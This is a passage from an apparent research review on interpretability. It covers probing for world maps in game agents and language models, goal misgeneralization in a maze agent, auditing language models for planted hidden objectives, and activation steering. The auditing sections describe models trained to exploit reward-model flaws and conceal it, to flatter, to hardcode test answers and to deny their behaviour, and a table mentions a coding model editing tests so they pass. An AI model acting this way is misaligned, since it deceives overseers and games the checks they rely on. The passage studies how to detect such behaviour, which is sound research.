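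The methods used on game-playing agents would apply with little change to language models with looped layers. For a model like Astra, researchers could train a probe on each pass through the repeated block, as they can for each tick of a DRC agent, and test whether a plan changes between passes before the model writes any text.

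## Can the state of the world be read out of both kinds of agent?

To cross a maze, an agent needs information about where it is, where the exit is and which squares are walls. Researchers can look for that information in the agent's activations and check it against the real maze. They have found maps of this kind in both game-playing agents and language models. But the map in the best-studied large language model is coarse, and attempts to change it have mostly failed. These results seem to depend at least as much on the shape of the network and on what researchers look for as on reinforcement learning.

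### A place for every square

The state of the board is unusually easy to read out of the Sokoban agent. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a version that plays on a board of 8 by 8 squares. Each of the agent's three layers has a hidden state of 8 by 8 positions, with 32 numbers at each. Convolution computes each position from its neighbours, so information about a square tends to stay at the matching position. To read a fact about the square in row 3, column 5, the researchers trained a linear probe on the 32 numbers at that position. For a fact with five possible values, the probe has only 160 weights, so it can't compute much by itself.

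Bush and colleagues also checked that the information is stored at the square it describes. Giving the probe the surrounding 3 by 3 patch hardly improved its score, but greatly improved the score of a baseline probe that used only the raw board. The agent had apparently already gathered what it needed from the neighbouring squares.

A language model receives the same kind of grid as tokens, in whatever form the prompt's writer chose. *From Text to Space* (Martorell, 2025) gives models a small grid as coordinates, a text layout or prose. The model might represent the goal's position at the goal's token, at the end of the prompt or in several places, at any layer and along any direction. Most of the concepts people want to find in a language model, such as whether it considers a test faulty, have no coordinates, and researchers can't look up the right answer on a board.

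The form of the input can also change a model's accuracy. Nagar and Tan's best Tic-Tac-Toe model was 73% accurate when the prompt described the board in words and 44% accurate when it drew the same board with text characters.

The state of a game can still be read out of a network that processes tokens. *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) compared two networks that simulate the Atari games Breakout and Pong, a transformer that processes discrete tokens and a diffusion model that generates images. Linear probes recovered the positions of objects from both, and nonlinear probes did only slightly better. These networks are simulators, not agents, but the result suggests that the type of input matters less than one might expect. The Sokoban agent learned from a symbolic grid that already labels the walls and boxes, not from pixels.

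### Boards inside transformers

The best-known evidence that a token-prediction model can represent the state of a board comes from Othello, a game in which players flip each other's discs. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, to continue game transcripts with legal moves. Like a game-playing agent, it started from random weights, but it learned by predicting tokens and received no reward. Its training data did not include the board or the rules.

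The researchers trained a separate nonlinear probe for each of the 64 squares and recovered with high accuracy whether it was black, white or empty. Linear probes did poorly, so, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes, the nonlinear probes may have been computing the board themselves. The researchers got better evidence by changing the activations until the probes' output showed a different board. The model then predicted moves that were legal on that board.

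In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Nanda and colleagues got linear probes to work by changing the labels. They labelled each disc as "mine" or "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move. To see why this matters, let $s$ be $+1$ for "mine" and $-1$ for "yours", and let $p$ be $+1$ when black is to move and $-1$ when white is. The colour of the disc, with $+1$ for black, is then

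$$c = s \times p$$

A linear probe computes a weighted sum, and no weighted sum of $s$ and $p$ equals their product. A linear probe for colour will therefore fail if the network stores $s$ and $p$ along separate directions, even though the network represents the board linearly. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that accuracy with relative labels rose from 90.8% in the first layer to 99.5% in the last three. The result also holds on a smaller 6 by 6 board. *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Zhang, 2026) reports 98.0% accuracy with relative labels and 75.5% with colours.

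Researchers studying Othello could guess the right description of the board because they knew the rules. When a linear probe fails on a language model, researchers may just have chosen the wrong description.

Transformers trained on mazes show something similar. In *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers* (2023), linear probes recovered the layout of a whole maze from the residual stream at one token, the marker where the path begins. The best model represented this layout by its second layer. *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (2024) identifies sparse autoencoder features for single connections between neighbouring cells. According to *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* (2026), some attention heads in these models also follow the maze's layout.

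A transformer can therefore learn a representation of a board that researchers can read square by square, without convolution or reinforcement learning. But these models are small. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reports that Othello-GPT has about 25 million parameters. Like the Sokoban agent, each model also had only one kind of world to represent.

### How far the Othello result goes

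Later work found limits even in this simple setting. In *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, Baldwin changed single squares in the model's representation of the board by adding a probe's direction at one layer. This often worked nearly perfectly, but flipping the disc at A1 also flipped the one at B2, and the model wrongly gave a low probability to a legal move. The probe's directions for the two squares overlapped, either because the model mixes the squares or because the probe had learned a correlation between them.

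Baldwin also replaced the whole residual stream with one computed from a different board. This worked best after layers 4 and 5, although the probes were most accurate at layer 6, so the layer with the most accurate probe is not always the best place to intervene.

He then trained a model on games in which each player preferred one corner of the board. Probes identified the preferred corner with 99% accuracy, but steering along the probes' directions had mixed success, and he couldn't fully reverse a preference. Probes on a model trained without these preferences reached 93%, because the discs on the board reveal the corner. The 99% accuracy is therefore only weak evidence that the model represents the preference itself.

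Researchers also disagree about whether the model represents a single, coherent board. Zhang's thesis cites an analysis that calls Othello-GPT's computation "a bag of heuristics", meaning many local rules that together give the right answer. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) repeats the experiment with models including Llama-2 and Qwen2.5, and claims more direct evidence that they learn the board. These views are partly compatible, since local rules could together produce activations from which a probe can read every square.

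### The map in GPT-OSS-20B

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test on a large, general language model. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, a text grid showing walls, open cells, a goal and the model's own position. The model saw the whole grid and chose one move at a time. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 cells, and each cell was one token.

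The researchers probed the last three tokens before the model began to reason, rather than those cell tokens, at layers 7, 15 and 23. These three tokens belong to the chat template and mark where the model's turn starts. The researchers joined each activation to the coordinates $(x, y)$ of one cell and trained a probe to predict that cell's type. Repeating this for every cell gave a full map.

On 11 by 11 grids, a nonlinear probe at layer 15 labelled 75.7% of cells correctly and a linear one only 39.1%. Arghal and colleagues conclude that the model encodes the grid nonlinearly. That may be true, but the comparison can't show it, because of how the linear probe works. Its score for cell type $c$ is

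$$\text{score}_c(x, y) = w_c \cdot h + a_c x + b_c y + d_c$$

where $h$ is the activation. A change in $h$ raises or lowers the score for "wall" by the same amount at every cell. The borders between cell types on the map are therefore straight lines, and each type can fill only one unbroken region. A probe like this can't draw scattered walls, even if the model stores each wall along its own direction. The linear probes for Othello had separate weights for every square, and the same design would be a fairer test here.

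The nonlinear probe found most of what matters for the task, though the walls were less clear. It labelled the true goal cell correctly 83% to 99% of the time, depending on grid size, and the agent's cell 72% to 100% of the time. But its precision was low because it also gave these labels to several nearby cells. The most likely cell for each was on average less than two steps from the true position, even on the largest grids.

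Overall accuracy fell from 75% before reasoning to 60% afterwards. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the representation from the layout of the grid toward the next move. This is plausible, but the model may still have access to the layout, since a transformer can attend to the original grid tokens without copying their information into its last token.

They then asked whether the decoded map explains the model's mistakes. Of the moves that were wrong on the true grid, 57.9% on average would have been right on the decoded one, so the model may have been pursuing the goal with an imprecise map. But overall, its moves fit the true grid better than the decoded map, which is odd if it acts on the decoded map. The researchers attribute this to reducing an imprecise position to a single cell. Allowing several candidate cells improved the fit, though some improvement was inevitable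 because more moves then count as right.

### Reading the next moves

Arghal and colleagues also trained a small transformer to predict the model's next ten moves from the same three tokens. It had to predict all ten at once, so that it couldn't use its own early guesses to work out the later ones. The researchers counted how often the first $N$ moves were all correct:

| Moves that must all be right | Before reasoning | After reasoning | Random guessing |
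|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.5% | 66.49% | 25% |
| 5 | 7.3% | Lower than before reasoning | 0.1% |

A score of 7.3% is far above random guessing, but a decoder could beat random guessing without detecting a plan, just by learning that routes often continue in a straight line. The model also chose each later move after seeing a new prompt and reasoning again. The results suggest that some information about the coming route is present, but they are weak evidence of a five-step plan.

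The equivalent probes on the Sokoban agent also read future moves, but the tasks and metrics are too different to compare the scores directly:

| | Sokoban agent | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|
| What the probe predicts | Future moves and box pushes at each square | The type of each cell and, separately, the next ten moves |
| Where it looks | 32 numbers at the matching position | Three tokens at the end of the prompt or of the reasoning |
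| Kind of probe | Linear | Linear and nonlinear for the map, a small transformer for the moves |
| Measure | Macro F1, which gives rare and common classes equal weight | Share of cells or of move sequences that are right |
| Effect of changing one layer | Usually redirects the agent | No change of move in 456 runs |

Bush and colleagues' comparison with a probe on the raw input carries over to language models. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) applies a similar check to models playing strategic games, including GPT-OSS-20B. A linear predictor given only the observable features of the game could easily recover how often an opponent had taken each action, but not two other quantities that depend nonlinearly on those features. The paper takes this as evidence that the models compute these quantities themselves. An untrained network would be a useful second control, because even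 random layers transform their input nonlinearly.

### Why changing the map mostly failed

Arghal and colleagues tested whether the model uses the information they had decoded. They took pairs of 7 by 7 grids that differed in the position of the agent or the goal and shared no best move. The model chose correctly on both grids before any intervention. They copied activations from one run into the other at all the grid tokens, at only the changed cells, or at the tokens just before or after the reasoning.

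Patching one layer at a time never changed the move, but patching all layers at once always did. According to the main text, this worked only at the grid tokens or at the token just before the answer. In a control where both grids called for the same move, patching left the move unchanged in all 144 runs, so it did not simply disrupt the model.

The researchers infer that the information is spread across layers. The results fit this, but the successful interventions don't show where the model stores its map. Replacing the grid tokens at every layer gives the rest of the network almost exactly what it would have received from a different prompt, and replacing every layer just before the answer may only copy in a decision the model has already computed.

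Some of the failures also occur because the model can still read what researchers left unchanged. If they change only the last tokens before the reasoning, the model can attend to the original grid while writing its whole chain of thought. If they change only the tokens after the reasoning, it can still read the original reasoning. The Sokoban agent has no such text to reread. Bush and colleagues added a probe's directions to one layer at each step. Depending on the layer, this made the agent take a longer route in 90% to 99% of specially designed levels, and push a box along a longer route in 56% to 81%. Random directions had these effects much less often.

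Changing only part of the network can alter a language model's output in other tasks. Nagar and Tan used interventions to locate their Tic-Tac-Toe model's choice of move in its late layers. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) reports that patching middle layers reliably moved a model's answers toward a different spatial path. Linear probes in that study explained at most 37% to 40% of the variation in spatial quantities. The representations overlapped little between tasks, so a direction found in one spatial task may be useless in another.

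Information that a probe can decode perfectly may still have no effect on a model's behaviour. Nagar and Tan showed their models Tic-Tac-Toe boards that no sequence of legal moves can produce. Probes separated these boards from legal ones perfectly at every layer, but the models kept playing as if the boards were normal.

### Game-playing agents without a board-shaped memory

The Sokoban agent's designers chose its layout. Many other agents trained by reinforcement learning compress everything into one list of numbers, so comparing them with the Sokoban agent can help separate the effect of architecture from that of training.

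Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, trained blind agents to reach a given point in simulated houses. The agents sensed only their own movement, and their recurrent memory had no spatial layout, but they reached the goal about 95% of the time in houses they had never visited. A linear classifier predicted from this memory, with 98% accuracy, whether the last action had caused a collision.

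The map was harder to read. The researchers trained a separate network to draw the free space around the agent's path from the agent's memory. They scored it by dividing the area where the predicted and true free space overlapped by the total area they covered. The average score was 32.5%, compared with 12.5% using the memory of an untrained agent moved along the same path. The trained agent had therefore learned to store something like a rough map.

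They also gave the agent's final memory to a second agent, which had to make the same journey. The second agent took shortcuts, and its score for path efficiency was 13 points higher than with an empty memory or one from an untrained agent. This shows that the memory contains useful spatial information. But the second agent learned to read that memory in training, so the experiment is more like using a very capable probe than editing the first agent's map.

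Agents with a depth camera showed no conclusive evidence of a map. Wijmans and colleagues suspect that agents build maps only when the task has no easier solution. The same may be true of GPT-OSS-20B, which can look back at the complete grid at any time.

Results from other recurrent agents are also uneven. In *Learning to Navigate in Complex Environments* (2016), the accuracy of a linear readout of position ranged from about 50% to 87.8% across agents and mazes. *Learning to Navigate in Cities Without a Map* (2018) reports that a decoder for an agent that navigated real city streets estimated the direction of the goal with an average error of 60 degrees, compared with 90 for random guessing.

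What can be decoded also depends on how the state is described. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025) describes foraging agents whose position relative to a fixed origin could be decoded up to 50 to 100 steps into the past and future, but whose orientation relative to themselves could not be decoded reliably. In Othello, the description that worked was relative to the player.

The blog post *Do Model-free RL Agents Represent Each Other's Intent?* tests whether agents with board-shaped memory represent a concept that isn't board-shaped, namely which corridor a partner will take. The author trained two agents with a modified Sokoban architecture to reach separate goals through three corridors. A linear probe's F1 score for predicting the partner's corridor rose from 0.344 at the start, about chance, to 0.903 by the fifth step. But adding the probe's direction to the agent's hidden state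 didn't change the agent's route. The author suspects that the agent uses a different direction to choose moves.

This is a small, informal experiment, but GPT-OSS-20B showed the same combination of good decoding and failed steering. The author then turned to agents that cook together in the game Overcooked and keep their whole state in 64 numbers. Adding a direction for "dish" lowered the team's score by 20 points, but with no squares to look at, the author couldn't tell whether the agent had misplaced a dish, or which one.

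## Can a goal be located when it comes from the prompt?

A map in an agent's activations shows where things are, but not which of them the agent is trying to reach. Researchers have come closest to finding a goal inside a network by studying a small maze-solving agent that learned its goal from reward. A language model usually gets its goal from a sentence in the prompt, so the same methods may find a representation of that sentence rather than of a goal the model pursues.

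### The cheese and the corner

Langosco and colleagues trained 15 networks to find cheese in randomly generated mazes. Each network has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers, and takes a small image of the whole maze as input. Reaching the cheese earned a reward of 10 and ended the episode. The networks differed only in where the cheese could be during training. The cheese was always in the top-right square for one network, anywhere in the top-right 2-by-2 block of squares for another, and so on up to 15 by 15.

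In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied the 5 by 5 network. When they put the cheese elsewhere in the maze, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes ignored it and headed for the top-right corner. The agent could still find its way through a maze, but it often went to the wrong place. This is an example of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent competently pursues something other than what the reward was meant to teach.

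To find out what determines whether the agent goes to the cheese or the corner, the researchers ran it in 10,000 mazes. They kept the 5,239 in which the cheese was outside its training region and the agent reached a square where it had to choose between the path to the cheese and the path to the corner. Always guessing that the agent would get the cheese was right 71.4% of the time. A regression on three distances was right 82.4% of the time. The agent was more likely to get the cheese if the cheese was close to the corner, a few steps from the square where the paths split, and close to that square in a straight line.

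The effect of straight-line distance is surprising, because the behaviour of an agent that only maximised discounted reward would depend on the number of steps. Mini and colleagues infer that seeing cheese nearby activates the goal of getting it. The evidence for this is fairly weak, because accuracy falls only to 81.7% without the straight-line distance, and its coefficient is zero or close to it in several of the other networks. Accuracy falls further, to 75.9%, without the distance from the cheese to the corner. The statistics better support the claim that the agent's pursuit of cheese depends on how close the cheese is to the corner, its old location.

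### One activation out of 32,768

About halfway through, the network has 128 channels of 16 by 16 values, or 32,768 activations. The researchers moved the cheese around and found eleven channels whose positive values followed it. They replaced the activations in these eleven channels with ones from another maze. This changed the agent's most likely move at the decision square in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore seem to carry some information besides the location of the cheese.

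They also edited the channels by hand. Setting a single activation in channel 55 to +5.5 often made the agent go to the corresponding part of the maze and ignore the real cheese. To measure this, they took the direct path to each square, with move $a_i$ from square $s_i$ at each of its $n$ steps, and averaged the agent's probabilities for those moves geometrically:

$$P_{\text{path}} = \left(\prod_{i=0}^{n-1} \pi(a_i \mid s_i)\right)^{1/n}$$

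Over all the open squares of 13 by 13 mazes, the probability of making the right move averaged 0.647 when the researchers edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all eleven channels. These figures are per move, so they are not success rates. At 0.647 per move, an agent follows a ten-step path without a mistake only about 1.3% of the time, although it may still arrive after a detour. The researchers also removed the cheese for this test, so it could not draw the agent elsewhere.

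The edit works worst for squares far from the route to the top-right corner. In the discussion of an earlier blog post by the team, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (Mini, Grietzer, Turner and colleagues, 2023), one of the researchers guessed that the success rates in the largest mazes were about 50% for the top left and 14% for the bottom right. The researcher had not measured either rate. Putting real cheese at the target worked better than any of the edits, which suggests that the network also tracks cheese in ways the researchers didn't find.

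### Belief or desire?

The team described the channels as part of the agent's "cheese-seeking motivation". Another reader of the blog post objected that channel 55 may only encode the agent's belief about where the cheese is. Changing the channel would then change where the agent goes but not how much it wants the cheese, just as telling someone that a café has moved changes where she walks but not how much she wants coffee.

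The researchers replied that "motivation" means whatever part of the computation attracts the agent to a place that normally contains cheese. They therefore count changing the agent's belief about the cheese's location as changing its motivation, since any motivation must consist of simpler operations that don't look like wanting. They also pointed out that different channels seem to make the agent more likely to seek cheese under slightly different conditions, which would be odd if all eleven only encoded its location.

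The reader accepted that motivation reduces to simpler parts, but doubted that editing beliefs would give reliable control over a smarter agent. It is hard to predict how an agent that makes complicated plans will act on a false belief. The researchers agreed, and said they were mainly interested in how training produces motivations.

Most of the evidence seems to favour the reader's interpretation. When the researchers subtracted a steering vector for cheese, the agent often behaved as if the maze had no cheese, and adding the vector did nothing. We would expect this if the vector affects whether the agent sees the cheese. To show that they had found something like a desire, the researchers would need an edit that changes whether the agent goes to the cheese without changing its information about the cheese. The differences between channels might lead to such an edit, but the team did not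 yet understand how the rest of the network uses them.

In a later study, by contrast, an agent with several targets had no separate channels for them; the same channels responded to every target, at different strengths. The agent was trained on Heist, a game in which it has to collect a blue, a green and a red key, in that order, before it can reach a gem. In a test maze without locks, it went to the blue key first 93% of the time. Adding 4.8 to every activation in one late layer made it go to the green key 94% of the time. Subtracting 5.8 made it go to the red key, but only 52% of the time. The researcher could not predict which shift would lead to which target.

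Adding the same number everywhere can't convey that a key has moved, so the shift looks more like a change in what the agent pursues. But it may still change a belief. Activations in that layer normally rise as the agent collects keys, so the agent may act as if it already had the blue one. The study used one game and mostly one checkpoint, but it still shows that researchers can't expect to find a dedicated channel for each goal, even in other maze agents.

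### Three sources of aims

The maze agent's goals could only have come from reward, but a language model's aims can come from the prompt, from dispositions that reward strengthened, or from associations it learned in pretraining. Take a coding model that someone asks to fix a bug:

| Source of the aim | Example | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt | It looks for the bug because the user asked | Change the request and see whether the aim changes |
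| Reward | It edits the tests so that they pass | Keep the request and compare the model with its version before reinforcement learning |
| Pretraining | It adds comments nobody asked for, because similar files have them | See whether the base model does it too, and whether it stops when the file looks different |

These checks are imperfect because the sources interact. An instruction may activate a habit that the model learned from text and that reward later strengthened. The comparison also needs the version saved just before reinforcement learning, because developers train models on example answers before that stage.

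When a goal comes from the prompt, a probe can detect it even if the model isn't pursuing it. Suppose a researcher asks a travel assistant for the cheapest flight in half her prompts and the fastest in the other half, then trains a probe to distinguish the two kinds of request. The probe will probably be almost perfect, because the prompts contain the words "cheapest" and "fastest". It would be just as accurate if the assistant ignored the request and always booked the first flight on the list.

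She can make the test harder by mentioning both goals in every prompt but assigning only one. A prompt might say that the previous customer wanted the fastest flight and this one wants the cheapest. A probe that passes still shows only which goal the prompt assigned. To learn which goal the model pursues, she has to find cases where it departs from the instruction and check whether the probe's output matches the instruction or the behaviour. She then has to change the representation and see whether the model books a different flight.

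Language models make one part of this easier, because a researcher can rewrite the instruction at will, which is like moving the real cheese. This gives the researcher pairs of runs that differ only in their goal, and a standard for judging edits to the activations. If an edit redirects the model less reliably than a new instruction does, the researcher has probably missed part of how the model represents the goal. Mini and colleagues drew this conclusion about the channels they edited.

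### The useless key

Arghal and colleagues used probes to recover a rough map of a grid from GPT-OSS-20B. They also tested whether the model would pursue something other than its instructed goal, by adding a key and a locked door that blocked the way to the goal. The model collected the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs.

They then removed the door, which made the key useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs. Its moves were optimal 97.2% of the time, and 75% of the suboptimal ones took it towards the key. In another set of grids, two paths to the goal were equally short and one had a useless key on it. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs, while a model with no preference would do so about half the time or less.

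The key seems to have influenced the route, but it lowered the success rate only slightly, if at all. On the grids with two paths, the model reached the goal in 71.4% of runs with the key and 75.5% without it. With about 100 runs of each, a difference of four runs could easily be chance.

Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the goal in the prompt conflicted with associations the model acquired during training, such as the one between keys and progress in games. This is plausible, but they did not test it. Another possibility is that the aim came partly from the prompt, since the system prompt defined the symbols for keys and doors, which could reasonably have suggested that the key mattered.

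Their conjecture also leaves open which part of training produced the association. Researchers could replace the key with an object that has no history in games, such as a pebble, and describe it in the same words. If the model still went for the pebble, the description would be the more likely cause. If it ignored the pebble, they could repeat the test on versions of the model from before and after reinforcement learning.

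### Looking for an objective someone has hidden

In both cases, the researchers could watch the agent choose between visible objects. An objective in a language model may be harder to see, and the model may deny having it. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tested whether people could find such an objective. They gave a model the objective of getting high scores from the reward model that grades its answers, including by exploiting the reward model's flaws, and trained it to conceal this. Four teams who didn't know the objective then investigated the model, and three found it.

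The teams used several methods. According to *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026), some identified the objective by inspecting active features in a sparse autoencoder. Marks and colleagues also introduced a method that needs no access to activations, in which an auditor makes the model write the user's next message. A model that has learned to hide something when answering as the assistant may reveal it when writing as the user.

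The game used only one model, and the teams could not repeat it once they knew the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made the test repeatable by using an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, as the investigator. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and hardcoding answers to tests. For each behaviour, they trained some models on example conversations and others on 40,000 invented documents that describe a model with that behaviour. They then used one of two methods to train each model not to confess, which gave 56 models in all.

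The investigator could always chat with the model, and usually had one extra tool. It then made ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if any of them was right. The table gives the results for chat alone and for five of the tools:

| Extra tool | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with many generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with many generated prompts | 53.2% |
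| Forcing the first words of an answer, with many generated openings | 51.6% |
| Reports from Petri, an automated testing agent | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't use the network's internals. Tools that use activations helped mainly on models trained on documents and then trained less effectively against confessing, where they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the models trained more effectively against confessing, these tools made the investigator slightly worse.

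Sparse autoencoders helped little overall but sometimes made a big difference. For a model biased against AI regulation, the investigator succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, whose features pointed it towards AI policy. But having the model continue raw text worked in 15 of 16. For a model that hardcodes answers to tests, the autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of programming problems. The investigator then asked general questions about puzzles and code, and never worked out what the model was doing.

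The programming example shows that these tools are far from finding a goal. An investigator can use a feature for a topic to decide where to look, but not to tell whether the model's goal is to solve the problem or cheat on it. Such a feature corresponds at best to a channel that tracks cheese. The autoencoder tool also used 50 general prompts. No tool that used activations helped to find one of the planted behaviours, which is to give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. This may be because nothing related to the behaviour is active until someone mentions Anthropic, whereas the cheese is almost always on the agent's screen.

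### How the planting affects the result

How easily auditors find an objective depends heavily on how researchers planted it. Szablewski and colleagues used seven training methods to give small language models harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, then applied several interpretability tools.

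One tool was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. With it, an investigator identified the quirk an average of 41.1% of the time in models that Szablewski and colleagues had trained directly, and 16.3% of the time in new models they trained on those models' answers. The average was 10.8% for the most realistic method, which changed part of the developers' original preference data so that the quirk arose during normal post-training. The results also varied with the quirk and the base model, and no training method consistently produced the quirks that were easiest to detect. Sparse autoencoders gave so little valid signal that the researchers left them out of the main results.

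The best results usually required comparing the model with a version from before it had the quirk. An auditor of a commercial model may not have a suitable earlier version, and even the model's developer may not know which version lacks the objective.

These results suggest that standard planting makes objectives too easy to find, but standard planting can also make them harder to find. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) examined models that other researchers had trained to follow a hidden rule, such as one about whether to buy a car. That training had reduced the quality of the models' ordinary conversation to 86% of the original model's. Wang and colleagues repaired much of the damage by retraining the models with direct preference optimization.

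They then compared how well an investigator could work out the rule before and after retraining. The investigator's tools included the logit lens, which applies the model's output matrix to activations from earlier layers to see which words they make most likely. It improved most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most, and it also worked better on the less damaged models from Szablewski and colleagues. These are correlations, and retraining may have changed other things. But they suggest that an interpretability tool can fail on a planted objective because the planting harmed the model, rather than because the tool is bad.

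A more basic limitation is that none of these objectives were planted with reinforcement learning. AuditBench used supervised training on examples or documents, and it used stored answers to train the models not to confess. Most of the behaviours are habits that can be described in one sentence, such as always flattering the user. Finding such a habit doesn't show that the model represents an outcome and chooses actions to bring it about. Every model in AuditBench has a planted behaviour, whereas an auditor of an ordinary model doesn't know whether there is anything to find.

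A closer equivalent of the maze experiment would use reinforcement learning to train a language model on tasks in which two goals always coincide, as the cheese and the top-right corner nearly did. For example, the prompt could ask for the cheapest flight, which would always be first on the list. Researchers would then reorder the list. If the model still chose the first flight, they could look for a representation that predicts this choice and is missing or has no effect in the model from before reinforcement learning. The prompt would still say "cheapest", so a probe that only detects the instruction would predict the wrong choice. An edit to that representation would also have to make the model choose the cheapest flight without changing what it reports about the prices or the order of the list, a test that channel 55 doesn't clearly pass.

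## Did activation steering carry over from mazes to language models?

The edits to channel 55 only make sense in a network whose activations form a map. The researchers who studied the maze agent also changed its behaviour with steering vectors, which don't need a map. Some of them soon tried steering vectors on GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. Of the methods that people say moved from game-playing agents to language models, steering vectors are the strongest example, although parts of the idea originally came from language-model research.

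### The cheese vector and the top-right vector

Mini and colleagues computed the cheese vector by running the network twice on the same maze, once with the cheese and once without. The agent was in its starting square $s_0$ both times. Let $A(m, c, s)$ be all the activations in the layer that contains channel 55, for maze $m$ with the cheese at $c$ and the agent at $s$. Then

$$v_{\text{cheese}} = A(m, c, s_0) - A(m, \varnothing, s_0)$$

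and the edited activations at any later square are $A(m, c, s) + \alpha\, v_{\text{cheese}}$.

In the starting square, subtracting the vector ($\alpha = -1$) is trivial, because it gives exactly the activations for the maze without cheese:

$$A(m, c, s_0) - \left[A(m, c, s_0) - A(m, \varnothing, s_0)\right] = A(m, \varnothing, s_0)$$

In every other square the terms no longer cancel, and the network had never been trained on such an edit. Even so, in a test on 100 mazes, subtracting the vector made the agent much less likely to turn towards the cheese at the square where it had to choose between the cheese and the top-right corner. Adding the vector did not similarly increase the agent's likelihood of turning towards the cheese.

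The vector from one maze also worked in another maze with different walls, but only if the cheese was within about two squares of its position in the first. The vector therefore seems to represent cheese in a particular place rather than cheese in general.

Turner, who supervised the project, describes a second vector in a blog post. A colleague had noticed that the agent headed for the top-right corner more strongly when it could get closer to it. Turner therefore took a maze, opened a path to the extreme top-right square, and subtracted the activations for the original maze from those for the altered one. (The formula in the main text of the paper has the opposite sign, but the appendix gives this order.)

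| | Adding it | Subtracting it | Using it in another maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese vector | No effect | The agent often ignores the cheese | Works if the cheese is in nearly the same place |
| Top-right vector | The agent is more likely to go to the corner | Almost no effect | Often works, but a vector from a small maze led the agent to the middle of a large one |

The researchers also subtracted the first vector while adding the second, and in some mazes the agent then ignored the cheese and went to the corner. The effect depended on the vector's strength. In one maze, adding half the top-right vector did little, while adding all of it pulled the agent strongly to the corner. Adding twenty times the vector made the agent much more likely to move down or left.

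Turner also tried the cheese vector on the other networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained. Subtracting it worked on every network that ever went out of its way for cheese, though less clearly on two of them.

Nobody has explained why each vector works in only one direction. If subtracting the cheese vector only hides the cheese from the network, adding it may do nothing because the network already detects the cheese. The top-right vector may work similarly. It comes from a maze with an open route to the corner, so adding it may make the network respond as if there were such a route. The researchers instead suggest that the network tracks how much priority to give the corner, and that the vector raises this priority. Their experiments don't show which explanation is right.

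### "Love" minus "Hate"

Before his team published any results on language models, Turner conjectured that the same arithmetic would change properties such as a model's tendency to be nice. He first gave this a probability of 60%, lowered it to 35% on 4 March 2023, and raised it to 65% five days later because of further results and related work he learned about.

The resulting method is Activation Addition, which Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, first tested on GPT-2 XL. It needs a prompt $p_+$ with the wanted property and a prompt $p_-$ with its opposite. If $h^l_+$ and $h^l_-$ are the residual streams for these two prompts just before layer $l$, and $h^l$ is the residual stream for the text the model is completing, the edited version is

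$$\tilde{h}^l = h^l + c\,(h^l_+ - h^l_-)$$

where $c$ sets the strength.

Take the prompts "Love" and "Hate", layer 6 and a strength of 5, with "I hate you because" as the text to complete. The steps are as follows:

1. Pad the shorter prompt with spaces, if necessary, so that both have the same number of tokens.
2. Run each prompt through the model up to layer 6, subtract the second set of activations from the first, and multiply the difference by 5.
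3. Run "I hate you because" up to layer 6, add the result to its first few token positions, and let the model continue as usual.

The tokenizer puts the same marker at the start of every prompt, so the difference between prompts is zero at that position. The edit directly changes only the next token or two, and the change reaches later tokens through attention. One completion was "you are the most disgusting thing I have ever seen" without steering and "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever" with it.

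The researchers tested whether steering merely has the same effect as inserting a word such as "Love" into the prompt. They computed a vector for "Anger" minus "Calm" at layer 20, and adding it made the completions abusive. When they instead added only the difference between the two words' embeddings, which are the vectors that represent words before the first layer, the completions became little or no angrier. Most of the effect therefore depends on what the earlier layers compute from the words.

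They also used perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better, to measure the side effects of a "weddings" vector. They computed the vector by subtracting the activations for a blank prompt from those for "weddings". The vector reduced perplexity to 0.875 of its normal value on sentences from documents that mention weddings. On other sentences the ratio was 0.994, so the vector did not worsen predictions there. Putting the word "weddings" in front of each sentence instead reduced perplexity to 0.890 of normal on the wedding-related sentences but raised it to 1.132 on the others. When the vector was added at the best layer, more than 90% of completions of a test prompt contained words about weddings, compared with about 2% without it.

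A random vector of the same size as the anger vector (at a strength of 1) made little visible difference to the text. The anger vector changed the content more, even though it changed the overall distribution of next tokens less. This is good evidence that the anger vector's effect depends on its direction and doesn't come just from disturbing the network.

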